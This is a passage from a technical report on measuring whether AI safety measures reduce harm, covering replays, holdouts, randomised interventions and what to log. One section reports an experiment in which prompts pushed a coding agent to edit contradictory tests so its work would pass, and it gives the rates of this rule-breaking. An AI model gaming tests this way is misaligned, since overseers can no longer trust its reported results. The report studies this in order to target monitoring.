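The polynomial method clearly improved on ordinary weighting, but its typical error was slightly larger than that of overlap weights, which estimate a different effect. Its main advantage over overlap weights was in its intervals.

In the real data, the choice of degree mattered more for one dataset than for the other. For right heart catheterisation, where these researchers found moderate overlap, polynomials of degree 1 to 4 all gave an increase in deaths of between 5.3 and 5.5 points. Their other dataset covered smoking and lung function in 439 young people, only 65 of whom smoked. The estimated effect of smoking on the volume of air a person can breathe out in one second went from −0.08 litres with degree 1 to −0.20 litres with degree 4. All the polynomial intervals included zero. Higher-degree polynomials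 fit the estimates more closely over the observed values of β, but that didn't make the extrapolated value more reliable.

The researchers left out children under nine because none of them smoked, which is a structural failure of overlap. The main example shows why they had to. At every β above zero, the low and high bands have no weight, so the estimate is always the middle band's −0.20 points. Extrapolating to β = 0 with any polynomial therefore gives an average effect of −0.20 points, or 2,000 harms prevented per million conversations. If q is 3%, that is more than the 1,590 harms that would have occurred without the measure.

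### Hidden confounding as a separate source of width

All the bounds after Manski's assume no hidden confounding. The assumption holds in the middle band of the main example because chance decides who receives the measure there. If human reviewers decided instead, and responded to signs of danger that the log doesn't record, the operator would also need a range for the traffic that does have comparisons.

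A common approach is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness*, build on it. Let U stand for whatever the reviewers noticed. The model limits how far U can shift the odds of treatment, meaning the chance of receiving the measure divided by the chance of not receiving it:

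1/Λ ≤ (odds of treatment given X and U) / (odds of treatment given X) ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Λ is 2, hidden information can at most double or halve a conversation's odds of receiving the measure.

In the worst case, reviewers could tell which conversations would end in harm without the measure, so let U be Y(0). By Bayes' rule, the treated half's harm rate without the measure then equals the untreated half's rate multiplied by the odds ratio for those conversations. The untreated half of the middle band had 150 harms, so without the measure the treated half would have had between 150/Λ and 150 × Λ. With the measure, it had 90. If Λ is 1.5, the measure prevented between 10 and 135 harms in the band. If Λ is 2, the possible effect ranges from causing 15 harms to preventing 210. The operator can conclude that the measure helped in this band if Λ is below 150/90 =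 1.67.

As with L, the log can't determine Λ. Cui and Li also argue that one limit for all cases is unrealistic, because a few cases may be certain to receive a treatment for reasons nobody recorded. They let a share δ of cases break the limit, including cases whose true chance of treatment is 0 or 1.

Even a small δ matters when harms are rare. Suppose Λ is 1 for most of the middle band, but 150 conversations in each half, or 0.5%, are exempt from the limit. All 150 harms in the untreated half might then have occurred in conversations that reviewers would never have treated, and the treated half might have had no harms without the measure. Or the 150 exempt treated conversations might all have ended in harm without the measure, in addition to the 150 harms expected among the rest. The measure's effect in the band could therefore be anywhere from 90 harms caused to 210 prevented.

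Neither parameter constrains q, because every high-band conversation received the measure, so the two sources of uncertainty add together. If the measure never raises harm, q is at most 10% and Λ is 1.5, the measure prevented between 10 and 3,335 harms. Hidden confounding accounts for 125 of the 3,325 between those bounds, and the lack of high-band conversations without the measure accounts for the other 3,200.

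## Replaying prompts and withholding the measure at random

Reanalysing the same log can't remove the uncertainty about the high band, so the operator needs new data. One way to get it is to run logged prompts again with the safety measure switched off. Hospitals have no equivalent, because doctors can't see how a patient who had an operation would have done without it.

### What a replay recovers

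Replaying a prompt without the measure produces one reply that the model might have written. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so several replays are needed to estimate how often the model would have written something dangerous.

A replay can't show what the user would have done next, and how much this matters depends on the measure. If the measure sends risky requests to a weaker model, replays show what the stronger model would have written. If the measure is a helpline banner above an unchanged reply, replays only produce the same reply, so the operator still doesn't know how users would have behaved without the banner.

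Replays can still narrow the bounds. Suppose the measure in the main example works only by changing the reply, and replays show that 28,000 of the 40,000 high-band conversations would have had essentially the same reply without it. The measure made no difference to those conversations, so if they account for 300 of the band's 800 harms, those 300 would have occurred anyway. Only the other 12,000 conversations have unknown outcomes without the measure. The missing harm rate q must then lie between 0.75% and 30.75%. For the treated traffic as a whole, the measure caused at most 440 harms and prevented at most 11,560, compared with limits of 740 and 39,260 without the replays.

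The replay has to match the live system, including the model version, the system prompt and the randomness setting. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) suggests a check that an operator can run with the measure left on. If 30% of the replays of certain prompts mention a helpline, about 30% of the logged replies to those prompts should too. If 45% do, something about the system has probably changed.

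### Conversations with many turns

Replay becomes less useful as a conversation goes on, because each reply affects the user's next message. If the measure changed the second reply, the user's third message responds to the changed version and may make no sense after a different reply. Even if users had an 80% chance of writing nearly the same message at each turn, the next five logged messages would all fit only 33% of the time.

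One way around this is to simulate the user. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people with conditions such as depression or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, and another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

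The researchers then split a conversation into two branches at the first reply that scored at least 7. In one test, they rewrote the user message before that reply to be calmer and had the chatbot answer both the original and the calmer version. The replies to the calmer messages were much less concerning. Because they regenerated the reply in both branches, ordinary variation between replies can't explain the difference.

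In the other test, which is closer to a safety measure, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let both branches continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the branch with the safer reply. The difference was about 0.4 points over five turns, with no significant decline. The analysis covered 482 branched conversations.

This suggests that changing a single reply can have effects that a one-turn replay would miss. But the size of those effects depends on the simulated user, which was instructed to stay in character and draw out unsafe replies. Real users might calm down sooner or leave. Clinicians rated the realism of the exchanges 4.15 out of 5 on average, but a particular person might still have written something different. The scores are also ratings of the replies, so they don't measure whether anyone was injured.

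An operator could test its simulator by having it continue logged conversations in which the measure was on. If real users left after 30% of refusals and simulated users after 5%, the operator would have little reason to trust the simulator's behaviour with the measure off.

### Combining replay with a small experiment

To estimate harm from replies, the operator has to know how users react to different replies. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small randomised experiment can provide this information. They study users who choose between language models, but the result also applies to a safety measure if we treat the system with and without the measure as two models.

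Write M for the reply and U for anything about the user that the log doesn't record. In the experiment, chance decides which version of the system, a, each user gets. Let h be the harm rate after reply m to prompt x:

h(x, m) = E[Y | X=x, M=m], measured in the experiment

The theorem is then:

E[Y(a) | X=x] = average of h(x, M) over replays of prompt x with version a

The proof has four steps:

1. Randomisation makes the version unrelated to U. The reply depends on the prompt, the version and chance, but not on U. Users who got different replies to the same prompt are therefore alike on average, so h captures the effect of the reply itself.
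2. People react to a given reply in the same way inside and outside the experiment, and the version affects harm only through the reply. The same h therefore applies in ordinary use.
3. Replays produce each kind of reply as often as the live system would. Averaging h over the replays therefore gives the harm rate for that prompt.
4. The experiment's prompts are representative of the traffic the operator cares about, so averaging over them gives the overall harm rate.

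Jin and Syrgkanis leave the ordinary log out of the formula and use it only to reduce random error once the experiment and the replays have identified the effect. They limit its role because people who like short answers may choose a model that writes them and also rate its answers highly. Comparing users who received the same reply doesn't remove this bias.

The main example shows what replay can add. Suppose the operator withholds the measure from a random 400 of the 40,000 high-band conversations. Replays show that the model would give a dangerous reply to 40% of the band's prompts without the measure and to 10% with it. In the experiment, harm follows 11% of dangerous replies and 1% of the others. Then:

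harm rate without the measure = 0.40 × 11% + 0.60 × 1% = 5.0%

harm rate with the measure = 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.0%

The 400 untreated conversations contain only about 160 dangerous replies, too few to estimate the 11% well. But the treated conversations contain almost 4,000 more, and by the theorem, the operator can use those too. Using them would reduce the margin of error for q from about 2.1 percentage points to about 0.4.

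That gain depends on how the operator classifies replies. If the measure also makes dangerous replies milder, estimates from the treated conversations will understate how much harm such replies cause without it. Dangerous replies may also follow different prompts in the two groups, so the operator has to compare similar prompts. If the measure is a hard block, no treated user sees a dangerous reply, and the operator can estimate the 11% only from the 400 untreated conversations.

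The theorem still requires overlap. It covers only prompts and versions in the experiment, and the replies that replay produces must be of kinds that also occur there. An experiment that leaves out the high band can't identify q. A large enough experiment could also identify the effect without replay, by comparing its two groups, but replay helps the operator learn more from a small one.

The first step's assumption that M is unrelated to U fails in multi-turn conversations, because a user's hidden traits affect their later messages, which affect later replies. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their result to a single exchange for this reason.

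### How much the log adds

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of using the log. One test asked which of 20 systems would best summarise each of a set of news articles. The table shows the average loss in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from following a method's recommendation instead of choosing the best system:

| Data used | 2,000 log entries, 20 experimental | 2,000 log entries, 200 experimental | 20,000 log entries, 20 experimental | 20,000 log entries, 200 experimental |
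|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

Using the log helped when the experiment had only 20 outcomes, but with 200 the experiment alone did slightly better. The differences are small, and gaps of about 0.003 may be due to chance. With 20 outcomes, the experiment-only method's loss fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew, even though that method ignores the log.

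A second test, on software bugs, showed that the log's usefulness depends on which outcome is measured. One method used the log to learn features of a proposed fix, such as its size, and then used the experiment to relate those features to quality. The method did well when quality meant a small, focused fix and badly when quality mostly meant that the fix worked. An operator whose logs record policy violations could have the same problem predicting injuries.

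In both tests, Jin and Syrgkanis created the log and the experiment by resampling a single pool of outputs. In the summary test, they also gave every system some chance of appearing in the log. A log collected under a strict threshold has no such overlap, so the good results for the log-only method don't carry over to the high band.

### Replies the model could have given

Athey and colleagues use the randomness in a model's replies as a natural experiment. Their method requires the operator to log at least one reply the model could have given but didn't, and how likely that reply was relative to the one the user saw.

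Suppose the operator wants to know whether suggesting a helpline reduces harm. For each of 100,000 risky conversations, the model writes two replies and the system shows one at random. These are invented results:

| Replies that suggest a helpline | Conversations | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30,000 | 1,200 (4.0%) |
| Only the one shown | 10,000 | 300 (3.0%) |
| Only the one not shown | 10,000 | 400 (4.0%) |
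| Neither | 50,000 | 250 (0.5%) |

A comparison of all users who saw a helpline with all who didn't gives harm rates of 3.75% and 1.08%, so the helpline seems to cause harm. This happens because the model suggests a helpline more often to people in danger. In the two middle rows, however, chance alone decided who saw the suggestion, and it reduced harm by 1 percentage point. In general:

effect = E[Y | only the shown reply has the feature] − E[Y | only the other reply has it]

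The comparison works even if the log contains nothing about the user, because both replies were written for the same person. When one reply is more likely to be shown than the other, the analyst weights each conversation by the inverse of the probability that its reply would be shown.

The estimated effect applies only to conversations in which the two replies differ. It excludes people who would get a helpline suggestion every time, probably those in the most obvious danger. The estimate also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the suggestion. If replies that mention a helpline are also warmer, it combines the effects of the warmth and the helpline.

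When the system doesn't record probabilities, the operator can estimate them by replaying prompts. Replaying each prompt a fixed number of times and inverting the resulting frequency makes the weights too large on average. Athey and colleagues instead replay the prompt until a set number of replies, such as five, have the same feature as the reply the user saw. If that takes 20 replays, the weight is 20/5 = 4. These weights are correct on average.

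This method can also evaluate a measure whose trigger is random. If the trigger is a fixed threshold, replaying prompts will never produce an untreated alternative, so the operator has to introduce randomness.

### What a holdout costs and reveals

A holdout is a small random share of eligible traffic from which the operator withholds the measure. If q is 5%, withholding it from 1% of the high band, or 400 conversations, leads to about 20 harms instead of 8. In return for those 12 extra harms, the operator can estimate q to within about 2.1 percentage points:

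1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 2.1%

The operator would conclude that q is between 2.9% and 7.1% and that the measure prevented roughly 420 to 2,100 harms in the treated traffic. It would no longer have to assume that the measure never causes harm or that harm has stayed the same since the launch. The holdout resembles the random time-outs that left 40 conversations untreated, but it is ten times as large, and the operator knows it is random.

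If q is 3%, the same holdout leads to only 4 extra harms but gives a range for q of about 1.3% to 4.7%. That range includes 1.85%, the rate at which the measure's overall effect is zero. To have about an 80% chance of ruling out 1.85%, the operator would need to withhold the measure from around 1,500 conversations, which would lead to 15 extra harms. If q is 1.5%, the measure is harmful in the high band, and withholding it from 400 conversations would prevent 2 harms.

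Because users may retry, the operator should usually withhold the measure from whole accounts rather than individual conversations. But outcomes within an account are usually correlated, which makes the estimate less precise. If each account has four high-band conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error grows from 2.1 to about 2.7 points.

### When withholding is defensible

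Hospitals face a similar choice when they update risk scores. A score may lead doctors to treat high-risk patients, who then do better, and a new model trained on their records will underestimate the risk. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes calculating no score for some patients, the holdout, so that their records can be used to train the next model. It finds that making the holdout too large is generally less harmful than making it too small. The harm from leaving more patients without scores grows at most in proportion to their number, while the harm from a poor model can grow faster than that as the holdout shrinks.

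That calculation adds up harm across all patients, but those in the holdout bear the risk for the benefit of others. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a case can be made for proceeding without consent if the outcome will not cause patients immediate serious harm and the patients are not in a compromised position. Withholding a reminder to take a break after a long chat might meet both conditions for most adults, but withholding a crisis banner from suicidal users would meet neither.

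Asking for volunteers to go without a safety measure avoids some of the ethical problems, but volunteers probably differ from the people who need the measure most. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* warns that a score trained on an unrepresentative group could indirectly harm patients in general. The paper also suggests randomising whole groups, so that patients receive the same care as others in their group.

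The best argument for a holdout is that the operator may not know whether its measure helps. If q is 1.5%, the measure does more harm than good, and the operator could run it for years without finding out. This argument is weaker if earlier evidence already suggests a large benefit. An operator that estimates q at 5% from old logs has good reason to expect withholding the measure to hurt people. If its best guess is close to 2%, the expected net harm from withholding is small and the information is more valuable.

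Some measures protect people who never use the system and so can't consent to an experiment that puts them at risk. Withholding a block on requests for help with biological weapons would be indefensible however small the sample, because a single failure could injure thousands of people.

An operator can limit the harm in other cases by deciding in advance when to stop. At the treated rate of 2%, it would expect 8 harms in 400 conversations and would see 16 or more less than 1% of the time, so it could end the holdout at the 16th harm. An estimate made at that point will tend to exaggerate q, and the rule works only if the operator detects harms quickly. The operator could also give the holdout an older safeguard instead of none, but it would then learn only how much better the new one is than the old one.

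### Ways to withhold less

The operator could raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 for a random 10% of accounts instead of for everyone at once. About 1,500 high-band conversations would then go untreated, and the operator could compare them with treated ones from the same period. The operator would still learn nothing new about conversations that score above 0.90. Athey and colleagues describe a similar idea used at the search engine Bing, where Bottou and colleagues added controlled randomness to the scores that determined where ads appeared.

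Operators often launch measures gradually to catch technical faults. If they choose the order at random, the launch also becomes an experiment. If the high band receives 1,000 conversations a week and the measure reaches another random quarter of accounts each week, 1,500 high-band conversations will have gone untreated by the end of the third week, including some of the most dangerous ones. Randomising the order causes no extra harm on average if the operator would have launched gradually anyway. But a measure can be launched this way only once, so the experiment can't show whether q changes later.

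A random delay is another option when a measure doesn't have to act at once. Srinivasan and colleagues had to assume that the length of moderators' delays was unrelated to users' behaviour, but an operator that set the delays at random would not need that assumption. The comparison covers only harm that occurs before the delayed group receives the measure, so a two-hour delay can't show the measure's effect over a month.

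The operator could also randomise only where it is unsure whether to use the measure, as it already does in the middle band. This is easier to justify for each user, since going without the measure raises their risk by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3 points in the high band if q is 5%. But because the middle band has 30,000 untreated conversations, withholding the measure there leads to about 60 more harms. That is five times as many as the 1% holdout causes, and it provides no information about q.

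### Randomising within an agent's run

Experiments on AI agents can avoid these costs if the agents work in a simulated environment. An agent may take dozens of actions in one run, so an operator can ask at which points a safety measure helps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, flip a virtual coin at every eligible point in a run to decide whether to intervene. This lets them estimate three effects:

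- the effect of intervening at one point while later interventions remain random
- the effect of intervening at one point and never again
- the effect of always intervening in certain situations, compared with never intervening

The first needs the fewest assumptions, because the probability of intervention is always one half. The other two have too little overlap in practice, because few long runs happen to follow the required pattern of interventions. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a statistical model of how the effect varies with the situation, and their margins of error are reliable only if that model is correct.

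In the first test, agents handled requests from simulated shop customers. The intervention was a review by a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, of a proposed action before the agent carried it out. Each agent completed 2,280 runs. For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, reviews improved the success rate for both lookups and record changes. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviews had almost no effect on lookups overall but helped with lookups of account details.

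The researchers also tested nine trigger rules, such as "review every request for order details", by running each one 456 times. Both these direct results and the estimates from the original randomised runs were positive for all nine rules, and eight of the direct results fell within the 95% intervals of the estimates. One randomised dataset therefore predicted fairly well how the different rules would perform.

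A second test used 3,096 runs per agent on a simulated phone. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing actions that involved time and calculations raised a score out of 100 by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing the construction of timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the study examined 49 groups of actions without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the largest effects may be due to chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such results in a new trial.

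The third test reversed the idea and measured when an attack does most damage. An agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash tried to solve programming problems, some of which had contradictory tests. After a failed attempt, it received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests. The table shows how much the hostile note increased rule-breaking across 1,218 runs:

| Situation | Increase in percentage points (95% interval) |
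|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 (0.6 to 6.1) |
| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 (2.9 to 15.9) |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| At least 80% of tests passing, but not all | 5.7 (2.3 to 9.2) |

The agent seems to have been most vulnerable when it was close to success or running out of attempts, although the first two intervals overlap. An operator could use such results to decide where to monitor agents more closely. But the study used fairly small models, and Sawarni and colleagues say stronger ones may respond differently.

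### Randomly reporting hateful posts

Outsiders can sometimes run an experiment without the operator's help. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) sampled 6,000 Twitter posts, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half to the company. This design is easier to defend because it adds enforcement to some posts instead of withholding it from others.

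Within three weeks, Twitter had removed about 3.5% of the reported posts and 2.1% of the others. Reporting a post did not significantly change how active its author was or how much hate they posted. But the users these authors had been replying to spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or ten minutes a week.

Jiménez-Durán concludes that moderation doesn't seem to change the behaviour of the people it punishes. The evidence for this is weak. Reporting led to only about 42 extra removals among 3,000 posts, so even a large effect on the people whose posts were removed would be hard to detect in the average.

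The result for the other users is puzzling for the same reason. Twitter also told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by another 6.6% of the reported accounts, with no penalty visible to outsiders. If reporting led to penalties in about 8% of cases, an average rise of 10% in time on Twitter would mean the affected users more than doubled theirs. Twitter didn't always send updates, so the true share may be higher, but the estimated effect still seems too large.

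The experiment also shows why an operator may need to record outcomes for people besides the user who triggered the measure. A study that followed only the authors would have found no significant effect on behaviour.

### What to log

An operator has to record some facts when it applies the measure, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later:

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Probability of receiving the measure, and the result of any random draw | Correct weights without a fitted propensity model |
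| Versions of the trigger rule and the classifier, with the threshold | Separating real overlap from changes in the rule |
| Risk score, without rounding | Comparisons just above and below the threshold |
| Reason for treatment, such as the score, a reviewer, a user report or a default after a fault | Separating fixed rules from human judgement and chance |
| What the user actually saw | Finding banners that failed to load and blocks that came too late |
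| Full prompt, earlier messages, system prompt, model version and randomness setting | Replay |
| At least one reply the model could have given, and its relative probability | Natural experiments within the model's own replies |
| A code linking conversations from the same account | Holdouts by account and tracking repeated attempts |

The operator should record the probability of treatment even when it is exactly 0 or 1, so that an analyst can see where weighting is impossible. The operator should also record the reason for treatment separately from the score, because a conversation that scores 0.95 may have received the measure only after a user reported it.

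The operator has to collect some of these records while the model is still available. Athey and colleagues note that companies have kept most older language models available but have withdrawn some, and once a model is gone, nobody can replay its conversations. Storing every sensitive conversation in full puts users' privacy at risk. The operator could instead replay a random sample immediately, label the replies and delete the text, but it could not relabel those conversations if it later changed its definition of harm.
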